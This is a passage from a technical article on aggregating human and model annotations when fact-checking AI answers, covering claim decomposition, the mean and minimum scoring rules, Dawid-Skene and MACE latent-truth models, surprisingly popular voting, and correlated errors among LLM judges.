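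The votes alone can't show which of these situations a project is in, so it makes sense to also ask annotators for an overall verdict and to send an answer back for review when they all reject it. In this example, the distance-based rule would avoid overruling the annotators, but only by marking one of the five claims "false" even though four of the five annotators accept it. The votes provide no basis for choosing which claim to mark.

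### Deciding which claims are the premises

Premise-based aggregation also requires someone to choose which claims are the premises, and different choices can produce different verdicts. Bovens and Rabinowicz show this with a claim that has several levels. Suppose an AI answer states that a drug was compared with a placebo or with standard care, and that it reduced deaths or hospital stays. The first annotator believes the comparison was with a placebo and that deaths fell. The second believes it was with standard care and that hospital stays fell. The third believes none of these four claims.

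If the project takes votes on the four basic facts, a two-to-one majority rejects each one, and the statement comes out false. If it takes votes on the two halves of the statement, a two-to-one majority accepts each half, and the statement comes out true. The label would therefore depend on how finely a program splits answers into claims. Conclusion-based aggregation avoids this problem because it never uses the parts.

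Dietrich and List consider it easy to choose the premises when some quantities clearly depend on others, but note that in a complex system such as the economy there may be no clear way to decide. In the earlier example of three economic forecasts, using the median number of workers and the median output per worker as premises gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, with output per worker at 106 thousand euros. Using median GDP and the median number of workers instead gives a GDP of 2,900 billion euros and output per worker of about 112 thousand euros. The same problem arises with the number of patients, the number of deaths and the death rate in a trial, because any two of them determine the third.

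It is reasonable to choose as premises the claims that annotators can check most directly and judge most accurately. For the trial, they can look up the numbers of patients and deaths in the report, and the project can calculate the rate. The project should choose the premises before it sees the votes, because someone who has seen them could pick premises that produce the verdict they want.

### Disagreement about the inference

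So far, everyone has agreed on how the premises settle the verdict, but annotators can disagree about that too. Suppose the verdict is "the treatment saves lives". Two annotators may agree that the trial was randomised and that deaths fell, but one may think the trial was too small to show that the treatment was responsible. If those two facts are enough under the guidelines, the project will label the verdict "true" even if every annotator thinks the inference is unsound.

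The project can instead treat the inference as another premise. In one of List's examples, experts judge whether greenhouse gas emissions exceed a threshold and, separately, whether emissions above that threshold would cause significant warming. Dietrich and List's model also lets the group judge the rule that connects the claims.

For the extra premise, it is better to ask annotators whether a randomised trial of this size, with this fall in deaths, would be enough to show that the treatment saves lives than to ask whether "if A, then B" is true. They can answer the first question whatever they believe about the actual trial. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so anyone who rejects A has to accept the conditional. Judgments of the two premises are then no longer independent, and Hartmann and Sprenger's theorem doesn't apply.

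If most annotators accept the two facts but reject the inference, the verdict is unproven and may still be true. The project therefore needs to label the two facts "true" and the verdict something like "not enough evidence". A model trained on such labels could learn to report that deaths fell in a randomised trial without claiming that the treatment saves lives.

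## Labelling whole answers or single claims in practice

When a labelling project designs the annotators' screen, it chooses whether they judge whole answers or single claims. If annotators give each answer one label, each annotator decides privately how to combine its claims, as in conclusion-based aggregation. If they label every claim and a formula combines those labels into a verdict, the project is using premise-based aggregation. Projects that check long AI answers now mostly label claims, but many benchmarks for testing automatic checkers still store a single human label for each text.

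### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual method for long AI answers, labelling each claim separately, goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked three AI systems for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. Earlier methods that failed any text with an unsupported part would have given zero to both a mostly accurate biography and a mostly invented one. Sentences were also too large a unit to label, since 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

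Suppose an answer about France states that "it" had 64.5 million inhabitants in 2026, excluding overseas departments. A checker, whether a person or a program, goes through these steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. Min and colleagues' annotators corrected a draft that InstructGPT had produced. *VISTA* also extracts what a sentence takes for granted, so "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields a claim about embroidery as well as one about the speaker.
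2. Make each claim self-contained, here by replacing "it" with "France" and keeping the year.
3. Find evidence. Min and colleagues used the English Wikipedia.
4. Label each claim. Their annotators chose between "supported", "not supported" and "irrelevant".
5. Combine the labels.

FActScore divides the number of supported claims in each answer by the total number of claims, then averages the results, excluding answers where the model declined to reply. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each and scored 58 percent. Two annotators independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88 to 96 percent of claims, depending on which model wrote the biographies.

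Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies because the assumptions roughly hold for them. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less.

Splitting claims into single facts isn't always worthwhile. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested it on claims that typically contained two to four facts each. Splitting didn't consistently improve accuracy, and it made checking two to four times as expensive.

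### Rules for combining claim labels

If a supported claim counts as 1 and an unsupported claim as 0, FActScore is the mean of the labels. The strict alternative is their minimum, which is 0 if any claim is unsupported. An answer with 34 supported claims out of 35 gets 0.97 under the mean and 0 under the minimum. With three labels, the minimum rule marks an answer "refuted" if any claim is refuted, "not enough information" if none is refuted but some lack evidence, and "supported" only if every claim has support.

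*VISTA* uses a broad version of the minimum when it compares its results with older benchmarks. A chatbot's turn counts as unverifiable if any claim in it isn't verified, including an opinion or an admission that the chatbot doesn't know something. As a training target, that rule would penalise a model for honest uncertainty.

A project also has to merge annotators' labels for the same claim. In the Japanese benchmark by Niwa and colleagues, "Supported" or "Refuted" overrides "NotEnoughInfo". They keep the label for opinions and other uncheckable statements only if all three annotators choose it, so a single annotator can cause an opinion to be labelled as a checkable claim.

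Combining this rule with the minimum would be risky. The benchmark's answers contain about 11 claims on average. Suppose the evidence settles none of an answer's 11 claims, but each of three annotators wrongly marks 1 percent of such claims "Refuted". The chance that at least one claim is labelled "Refuted", which would make the whole answer "Refuted", is 1 − 0.99³³, or about 28 percent. A majority vote on each claim would reduce that chance to about 0.3 percent. Niwa and colleagues avoid the problem by evaluating claims individually.

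### Whether annotators apply the strict rule

Researchers usually count a summary as faithful only if its source document supports every sentence. Most benchmarks collect one label per summary, on the assumption that annotators applied this rule. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators instead approve summaries that are mostly right.

They tested five open-weight language models as judges (three sizes of Qwen3, one Llama and one OLMo) on four benchmarks. Each judge read the source document and one sentence of the summary at a time, and answered 1 if the document supported the sentence and 0 if it didn't. The researchers then calculated how well the minimum and the mean of these scores correlated with the benchmark's label for the whole summary, using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. If annotators applied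 the strict rule and the judges made no mistakes, the minimum would have a correlation of 1 and the mean a lower one.

| | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1,017 | 644 | 563 | 20,000 |
| Correlation for the minimum (Qwen3-32B) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Correlation for the mean (Qwen3-32B) | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Judges for which the mean did better | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
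| Approved summaries in which every judge flagged a sentence | 2% | 40% | 7% | 14% |
| Flagged sentences that manual review confirmed as unfaithful | 10 of 13 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 24 of 27 |

The mean matched the labels better in 16 of the 20 comparisons, though often only slightly. A small gap can still reflect a strong tendency toward lenient labels. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect judge, the mean led by only 0.03 when 60 percent of the labels followed a lenient rule, under which any summary passed if at least half its sentences were right.

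The manual review is easier to interpret. A reviewer from the research team read up to 25 approved summaries per benchmark and checked the sentences that all five judges had flagged. Of these 78 sentences, 61 were unfaithful. In one, Barcelona were six points clear, but in the source the manager was six games away from winning the title. Some confirmed errors were trivial, such as a leftover invitation to click for Manchester United news.

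Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within sentences. They split each of about 10,000 summary sentences, which people had labelled individually, into about five claims. The mean beat the minimum for every judge on both datasets. All five judges agreed that at least one claim was unsupported in 14 percent of approved sentences in one dataset and 10 percent in the other. But manual review confirmed an error in only 9 of 20 such sentences, so automatic flags were less reliable at this level.

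### What the correlations can show about annotators

HaluEval provides the clearest statistical result but no evidence about annotators, because nobody judged its summaries as wholes. It treated existing reference summaries as faithful and used ChatGPT to write false ones. AggreFact-Other's texts include answers and isolated claims, and the reviewer found 54 percent of the sampled sentences too fragmentary or unclear to label. That left only 28 sentences for measuring the judges' accuracy on this dataset.

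AggreFact-CNN combines labels made under different rules. A summary from the SummEval dataset counts as consistent only if every annotator gave it the top mark, while one from FRANK counts as consistent if a majority found no error. A single objection among three annotators would therefore make a summary inconsistent under the SummEval rule but not under the FRANK rule. In other source datasets, annotators marked errors word by word, and any marked error made the summary inconsistent. If a summary from one of these datasets contains a false sentence but is labelled consistent, the annotators probably missed the error, since marking it would have changed the label.

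Errors by the judges could also favour the mean, since one false alarm sets the minimum to 0 but only lowers the mean slightly. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, strict labels would still match the minimum better if the judges' error rate stayed below a threshold. The threshold was 17.5 percent for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2 percent for AggreFact-Other, while any rate below 50 percent was low enough for the other two. The judges' estimated error rates ranged from 10 to 29 percent, all below the relevant threshold. Zhang and colleagues write that the confidence intervals were also below the thresholds, but their detailed figures show all five intervals for AggreFact-CNN extending above 17.5 percent.

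The proof also assumes that judges are equally likely to err on faithful and unfaithful sentences. But the researchers told the judges to mark a sentence unfaithful when in doubt, which makes errors on faithful sentences more likely.

Even with perfect judges, the correlations couldn't show whether annotators were being lenient or missing errors. Suppose an annotator applies the strict rule but overlooks each false sentence half the time. They would approve half of the summaries with one false sentence and a quarter of those with two. The labels would then rise with the share of correct sentences, much as if the annotator were averaging. Clearer instructions might correct leniency, but missed errors call for making annotators check each sentence.

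Two other studies support the more modest conclusion that approved texts often contain errors. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) examined 101 summaries that were labelled "consistent" in an AggreFact benchmark but that GPT-4 flagged as inconsistent. A human annotator agreed that GPT-4 had found a real inconsistency in 80 of them, so at least 6 percent of the benchmark's labels were wrong.

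For *VISTA*, three linguistics students relabelled 227 chatbot turns from four older benchmarks claim by claim, with high agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83). Most of their changes were from verifiable to unverifiable. Of the 52 turns changed this way, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims, and the other 18 contained opinions or expressions of uncertainty, which the older datasets may have treated differently. Six turns changed from unverifiable to verifiable because earlier parts of the conversation supplied the missing support. The researchers note that some of the changes may be due to different instructions, not just to splitting the answers into claims.

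### Why this is not the voting paradox

In the voting paradox, every annotator is consistent, and the contradiction appears only when a project combines their votes. An averaging annotator contradicts themselves by approving a summary while rejecting, or being ready to reject, one of its sentences. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each person's judgments are consistent.

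The remedies also differ. Requiring unanimity prevents contradictions when each annotator is consistent, but it doesn't help if all three overlook the same error and approve the summary. Adding annotators doesn't help either if most tend to approve texts that are mostly correct. A project can instead collect labels for each sentence and calculate the verdict from them, as premise-based aggregation already does. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the original annotators about individual sentences, so they inferred the inconsistency from the judges' scores and their own review.

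### Bad splits and lost context

Claim labels depend on how well the answer was split into claims. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers about veterinary medicine, examined 120 text segments and found problems in 11 of the splits. Five slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, and two left a reference such as "it" unresolved. Correcting the splits changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, but changed the average score across all 120 segments by only 0.006.

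Some rarer faults may do more damage. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a model did not split a compound statement, the checker sometimes accepted it on evidence for only one part. According to *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a model that splits a text can also replace the text's claims with its own knowledge. For example, if an answer claimed that Japanese ambulances charge a fee, the splitter might write that they are free, and the checker would then approve a claim the answer never made. The researchers did not measure how often this changes the final score.

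Smaller claims are easier to label but lose context. A figure for France's population can't be checked properly without its year and the fact that it excludes overseas departments. If the claim includes both details, the answer loses all credit for it when one is wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a core statement with its qualifiers attached and scores each piece separately, so a population claim with the wrong year loses only one point out of three. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its scores were slightly closer to human FActScores than those of VeriScore, which keeps the details inside a single claim. With one checking model, for example, the average error was 0.082 for TriQua and 0.090 for VeriScore. Partial credit is still questionable here, because a population of 64.5 million can't be judged right or wrong without a date.

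Splitting a conversation into separate claims can hide contradictions. One claim might be that the assistant has a brother in the city, and another that it has a brother elsewhere. Both could be true if the assistant has two brothers, but the dialogue may make clear that there is only one. In the *VISTA* experiments, GPT-5 detected 15 percent of contradictory turns when it checked extracted claims without the full dialogue, and 86 percent when it had the dialogue.

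Context can also make a checker too lenient. When Niwa and colleagues gave a Japanese model the question and the whole answer along with the claim and evidence, the share of claims it labelled "Supported" rose from 54 to 93 percent, even though they told it to judge only the claim. All four open models they tested became much less accurate, while the two commercial models changed comparatively little. It is therefore safer to use the context to write a self-contained claim, then have the checker judge that claim without the rest of the answer.

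### Misleading answers made of true claims

An answer can mislead even if every claim extracted from it is true. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give the example of Amy, whose partner Mike is violent towards her. She leaves him and later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence, although each event happened.

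The researchers had a language model rewrite 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes with the events in the wrong order. They then measured how often a checker would score a correct summary above a misleading one. FActScore reached 50 percent, no better than guessing. The best result, 64 percent, came from GPT-4o mini judging the whole text. Newer models may well do better on whole texts, but a stronger model can't improve FActScore's result if the checker is never given the order of events.

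These summaries arguably do contain a false claim, that the outing came before the violence, which the splitter failed to extract. Zheng and colleagues' own method accordingly checks the order of events as well as the events themselves, and it outperformed the existing claim-based methods by more than 8 percent. But a project can extract only the kinds of implication it has thought of. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a missing fact produces no claim to label, and *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that factual news previews mislead mainly by leaving out background. Annotators therefore need to judge whether the whole answer would give a reader a false impression, as well as label its claims.

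### Claims that matter more than others

An answer can be wrong even when most of its claims are true. For example, a model asked how many planets the solar system has might answer "nine" but then correctly describe all eight. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi et al., 2025) tested this weakness of claim-level scoring on answers to 6,733 questions by falsifying or removing the most important piece of information in each answer. FActScore fell by only about 5 to 7 percent when that information was false and hardly changed when it was missing.

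Wanner and colleagues have a language model mark the claims that are vital to the question, and they fail the answer if any of those is unsupported. Answers to questions with a single correct reply contained about 22 claims, of which only four or five were vital. This method applies the minimum rule only to the vital claims, so mistakes in side remarks don't fail the answer. To detect omissions, they compare the answer with a separate list of vital facts drawn from source documents.

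Someone still has to decide which claims are vital, and in the Japanese benchmark annotators did so by majority vote. They judged that a quarter of the claims answered the question directly. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on these claims than on supplementary ones. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, labelled 67 percent of the direct claims correctly and 77 percent of the supplementary ones. A checker's average score can therefore overstate its reliability on the claims that directly answer a user's question.

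### Small labelling errors in long answers

Labelling errors accumulate as answers get longer. Two annotators who are each right 95 percent of the time and err independently agree on about 90 percent of true-or-false labels, close to the rate Min and colleagues observed. The table applies the 95 percent accuracy, and a higher one, to an answer with 35 claims.

| | 95% accurate labels | 99% accurate labels |
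|---|---|---|
| Fully correct answer passes under the minimum | 17% | 70% |
| Answer with one false claim passes under the minimum | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Average score of a fully correct answer under the mean | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Average score of an answer with one false claim under the mean | 92.4% | 96.2% |

At 95 percent accuracy, the minimum rejects nearly every flawed answer but also 83 percent of perfect ones. The mean is less sensitive to labelling mistakes, but it barely distinguishes a flawed answer from a perfect one, because the 2.6-point difference between them is smaller than the typical random variation of about 3.7 points in a single answer's score. A project that uses the minimum on long answers therefore needs extremely accurate labels or a second check of every claim that would fail an answer.

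The kind of labelling error also affects the final verdict. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had a language model judge the rumours with the help of the claim labels. Splitting clearly improved the verdicts only when each claim came with its own evidence. Repeating the whole rumour's evidence after every claim didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. Labelling errors harmed the verdicts less when the labeller had abstained than when it had confidently chosen the wrong label. A "cannot tell" option therefore protects the final verdict as well as the individual label, provided the combining rule doesn't treat an abstention as a refutation.

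## Estimating one true answer from annotators of unequal reliability

Whether a project labels whole answers or single claims, it has to merge several people's judgments of the same item. A plain majority vote counts every judgment equally, although some annotators are more reliable than others and the project usually doesn't know which ones. A latent-truth model estimates both the correct answers and each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves.

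### The hidden answer and the error tables

The best-known model of this kind comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to reconcile patient histories taken by different doctors. It is still a standard point of comparison, for example in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026). For true-or-false claims it has three ingredients:

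- a hidden answer for each claim
- the share of all claims that are true, π
- an error table for each annotator, which gives the probability of each label when the claim is true and when it is false

The probability of the labels that a claim received is then

π × (product of the annotators' probabilities if the claim is true) + (1 − π) × (product of their probabilities if it is false).

Multiplying this quantity across all claims gives the likelihood of the dataset, and the best estimates of π and the error tables are the ones that maximize it. Multiplying the annotators' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent given the true answer.

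Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false before anyone labels it. One annotator, who is right 90 percent of the time, labels it "true", and two others, who are each right 60 percent of the time, label it "false".

- If it is true, these labels have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If it is false, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.144 / 0.180, or 80 percent, although the majority called it false. It would take six of the weaker annotators to outweigh the stronger one.

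An error table holds more information than a single accuracy figure, because people can err more in one direction than the other. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give an example with two categories, relabeled here as "true" and "false", in which only 20 percent of claims are true.

| | Says "true" when the claim is true | Says "true" when the claim is false | Label for this claim |
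|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 75% | 40% | true |
| Annotator 2 | 65% | 30% | true |
| Annotator 3 | 90% | 20% | false |

The two products are 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768, so the claim is only 11 percent likely to be true. With even prior odds it would be 34 percent likely, so the annotators' habits alone outweigh the majority vote, and the rarity of true claims lowers the probability further. An annotator who answers "true" 90 percent of the time, whether or not the claim is true, has no effect on the result because their label multiplies both products by the same number.

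### Estimating answers and reliabilities together

With known answers, a project could simply count each annotator's errors. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes the Dawid-Skene model as an approximation to this ideal for projects that have no known answers. It alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximisation, or EM:

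1. **Estimate the answers.** Use the current error tables to calculate how likely each claim is to be true, as in the examples above.
2. **Estimate the reliabilities.** Treat those probabilities as fractional answers and recount every annotator's errors.

Suppose three claims currently have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 of being true, and an annotator labelled them "true", "true" and "false". The expected number of true claims is 2.0, of which the annotator accepted 1.7 (0.8 + 0.9). The expected number of false claims is 1.0, of which the annotator rejected 0.7. The annotator's new error table therefore shows a rate of 85 percent for accepting true claims and 70 percent for rejecting false ones. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

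The procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall, although Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure". According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the quality of the result is hard to characterise in general. Swapping "true" and "false" in every hidden answer and every error table also leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the labels alone can't show whether a group is mostly right or mostly wrong. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts every accuracy between 50 and 100 percent, which assumes that annotators do better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model fails if too many annotators consistently give wrong answers.

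The Dawid-Skene model helps most when annotators differ widely in reliability. In a simulation for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), two of twelve annotators were adversarial. With five labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4 percent of the correct labels and majority voting recovered 87.3 percent, a gap of 7.1 percentage points. Replacing the two adversaries with mediocre annotators narrowed the gap to between 3.0 and 3.5 points.

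An annotator's error table is hard to estimate from only 20 or so labelled claims. Xu and Jurgens report that treating annotators as members of a common population is a good compromise, because it pulls the estimates for people with few labels towards the group's average.

### Careless annotators

Some paid annotators rush, choosing the first option or clicking at random. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) introduces a simpler model based on this behaviour. In this model, an annotator either reports the true answer for an item or ignores it and follows a personal habit, such as always choosing "true". MACE estimates how often each person reports the true answer (their trustworthiness) and what their habit is.

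Suppose annotators guess evenly between two labels when they aren't paying attention. Someone with a trustworthiness of 0.8 is then right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90 percent of the time, and someone with a trustworthiness of 0.2 is right 60 percent of the time. These are the annotators in the first example. But if the second annotator always chooses "true" when not paying attention, their "true" is weak evidence, while their "false" is nearly conclusive because they choose it only when paying attention.

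Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on the 800 pairs of texts that Endriss and Fernández also used. It matched 93 percent of the reference labels, compared with 90 percent for majority voting. On 462 judgments about the order of events, MACE matched 94 percent and majority voting 93 percent. When MACE withheld the tenth of its labels it was least certain about, its accuracy rose to 95 percent on the text pairs and 97 percent on the event judgments. In a training set, though, the withheld claims may be the ones a chatbot most needs to learn to hedge.

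Hovy and colleagues assumed that annotators who try are always right, and acknowledged that this is unrealistic. Their model therefore treats a careful person who misreads a clinical trial the same way as someone who never read it.

### When the majority shares a misconception

Both models infer reliability from agreement, which fails when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose four annotators and a specialist judge 100 claims. All five judge 70 of them correctly. The four annotators share a misconception about the topic of the other 30, so only the specialist judges those correctly.

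The four annotators are 70 percent accurate and the specialist is 100 percent accurate, but the Dawid-Skene model estimates the reverse. Because the four always agree, their answers become the estimated truth, and the specialist appears to be wrong on 30 claims. Better starting values don't help, because the model assumes that annotators make errors independently. If four people were each wrong on 30 percent of claims, independent errors would make all four wrong together on less than 1 percent of them. Under the model's assumptions, it is much more likely that the specialist made 30 mistakes alone.

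The model also gives the misconception a probability close to 100 percent, even though it received only four of the five votes, or 80 percent. A chatbot trained on these probabilities would learn to state the misconception without hedging.

Such errors occurred in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022), where laypeople estimated whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Their final predictions favoured success for every study and were correct about 40 percent of the time. Weighting the participants by agreement would probably have given the optimists more influence.

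### Test questions and expert anchors

One fix is to mix in questions with known answers, which measure annotators' accuracy without relying on agreement. Hovy and colleagues found that adding such questions made MACE more accurate. In a related approach, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models and used 400 human labels to set the starting values of the Dawid-Skene loop. Starting from human labels makes a reversed solution less likely, but later rounds can still move away from those labels.

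Test questions measure reliability only if they cover the topics people get wrong. In the example, the four annotators would get a perfect score on questions drawn from the 70 easy claims. The test also needs many questions. Someone who gets 80 out of 100 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 72 to 88 percent.

Even correct error rates may not be enough. Suppose test questions establish that the four are each 70 percent accurate and the specialist 95 percent. When all four contradict the specialist, the model multiplies their individual odds of being right to get (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and compares that with the specialist's 19 to 1. It then puts the probability that the misconception is true at 61 percent, because it counts one shared error as four separate pieces of evidence. It is safer to have the specialist settle the claims on that topic and to enter those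 answers as known, so the model can't change them.

### Asking annotators what others will say

A project can sometimes detect a misconception without knowing the correct answer. In "surprisingly popular" voting, people give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. The answer that gets more votes than people predicted wins, even if only a minority chose it.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no and expected to be outnumbered. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted, which made it the surprisingly popular answer.

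The theory behind this compares two possible worlds. Suppose 60 percent of people would answer "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 percent would if it were. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the "yes" share fall between 60 and 90 percent. If 60 percent actually answer "yes", that share is lower than predicted, so "no" is correct. Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem, because both sides were about equally sure in the Philadelphia case.

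The method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. On the 290 questions that also asked for confidence, it made 24.2 percent fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting.

The gain was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge. In the general-knowledge study, people predicted a fairly even split on 81 percent of the questions, so their predictions seldom overturned the majority answer. People who find the prediction difficult tend to guess 50:50, which brings the result closer to an ordinary vote. The method also needs some people who know the answer and realise that others don't. If everyone has seen the same misleading page, the surprisingly popular answer may be wrong too.

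None of these tests involved annotators checking AI answers against supplied evidence. A panel of three would also be very small for comparing actual and predicted vote shares, since the actual share can take only four values. The method looks more useful for a few important claims on which a project suspects a common misconception. It could also help with the rankings that train reward models. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extended it to rankings and found that it outperformed conventional voting rules, even when the votes and the predictions were each no better than guessing.

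### Why larger groups improve but stay fallible

Two theorems by Dietrich and List describe how shared errors affect large groups. Both concern the median answer, which for true-or-false labels is the majority vote. Theorem 4 extends Condorcet's theorem to numbers and to multiple questions. It assumes that people are independent, equally good, and competent on every question, meaning that each has a better than even chance of not guessing too low, and likewise of not guessing too high. The median then becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its error rate approaches zero. Contradictions between linked claims also disappear, because the true answers are consistent with each other.

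Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, since people share evidence and influence one another. In Theorem 5, they therefore treat the shared evidence as part of the situation in which people judge. Given that situation, people's remaining errors can be independent, but people may no longer be competent, because some evidence is misleading. The theorem requires only a tendency to be competent, meaning that an accuracy of, say, 60 percent is at least as probable as an accuracy of 40 percent, and likewise for every other pair of accuracies equally far above and below one half.

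Suppose annotators using the web pages a project supplies are 90 percent accurate on half of the claims, 60 percent accurate on 30 percent of them, and 40 percent accurate on the remaining 20 percent.

| Annotators | Claims the majority gets right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 11 | 78% |
| Limit for very large groups | 80% |

Adding annotators makes the majority less accurate on the misleading claims, where annotators are 40 percent accurate, but more accurate by exactly the same amount on claims where they are 60 percent accurate. Because the latter are more common, the group's overall accuracy improves. As in the earlier example of misleading pages, that accuracy has a limit, here 80 percent. To raise the limit, the project has to change what the annotators share, for instance by having some of them search for their own evidence.

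### How many independent votes a panel contains

Shared errors also affect panels of language models, which many developers now use in place of human judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

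A panel's number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average would be as stable as the panel's. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would provide only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

| Accuracy | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine models | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
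| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid-Skene recovered little of the lost accuracy and did worse than a plain vote on MNLI. Combining models from different companies didn't help much either, since they were only slightly less correlated than models from the same company. When all nine models agreed on an MNLI item, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

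The first three datasets contain language-inference tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and their "correct" answer is the majority view of 100 people. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings that most people didn't choose. RewardBench has fixed correct choices for which of two answers is better, and the panel had 2.0 effective votes on it. The nine models are older than today's leading ones, so the exact figures may have changed. Kohli estimates that ten people provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, but that comparison favours people, because a misconception held by most of them counts as correct.

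Too little disagreement can be a sign that annotators share errors. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated that 20 independent advisers who are each 90 percent accurate would split with at least two members on each side 61 percent of the time, although their majority would almost always be right. A panel that splits much less often than its accuracy predicts probably has shared errors, unless easy questions explain the agreement.

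### How well crowds match professional fact-checkers

Ordinary people can do reasonably well at judging factual claims. Soprano (2023), in *In Crowd Veritas*, collected thousands of judgments from crowdworkers and found that they often agreed with experts' judgments. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) compared crowdworkers with PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, on statements about COVID-19. The crowd's typical rating rose with PolitiFact's, so crowdworkers could put statements in roughly the right order, a weaker result than labelling each one correctly.

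In that study, the mean of the workers' ratings agreed best with PolitiFact, followed by the median and then the most common rating. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) also found that the mean worked best and that the most common rating made some false statements look too true. For example, if six workers rate a false statement 4 out of 5 and four rate it 0, the most common rating and the median are both 4, while the mean is 2.4.

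Dietrich and List prefer the median partly because a few extreme answers can't move it. That protects against careless workers, but it can discard the judgment of a minority who found the decisive evidence. But in the forecasts that *Predicting replicability* (2021) analysed, the mean had the largest average error of four methods (0.42). Counting each forecast as a yes or no and taking the share of yes votes had the smallest (0.39). A project should therefore compare these methods on claims with known answers before choosing one.

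These comparisons treat the professional verdict as the truth. The specialists who labelled news claims for *NewsBench* agreed only modestly with one another, so some of the crowd's apparent errors may be on cases where professionals would also disagree.

### One answer under one reading

Latent-truth models assume that a claim has one answer under one reading, so, as Xu and Jurgens point out, they attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators and never to an ambiguous item. Some versions, such as GLAD, also estimate how difficult each item is, though a difficult item in GLAD still has only one answer. Others estimate a separate answer for each subgroup of annotators.

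The claim that Lawson "was first established in 1975" is true of the Japanese company but false of the brand. If most annotators have the company in mind, the model counts the others' answers as errors, lowers their estimated reliability and gives them less weight on unrelated claims. Differences in the standard of proof cause a similar problem. If some annotators reject the claim that "most states" doubt the Security Council's legitimacy because they want more evidence, the model will estimate that they often miss true claims. It then corrects for their strictness, so in practice its answers follow the majority's standard of proof.

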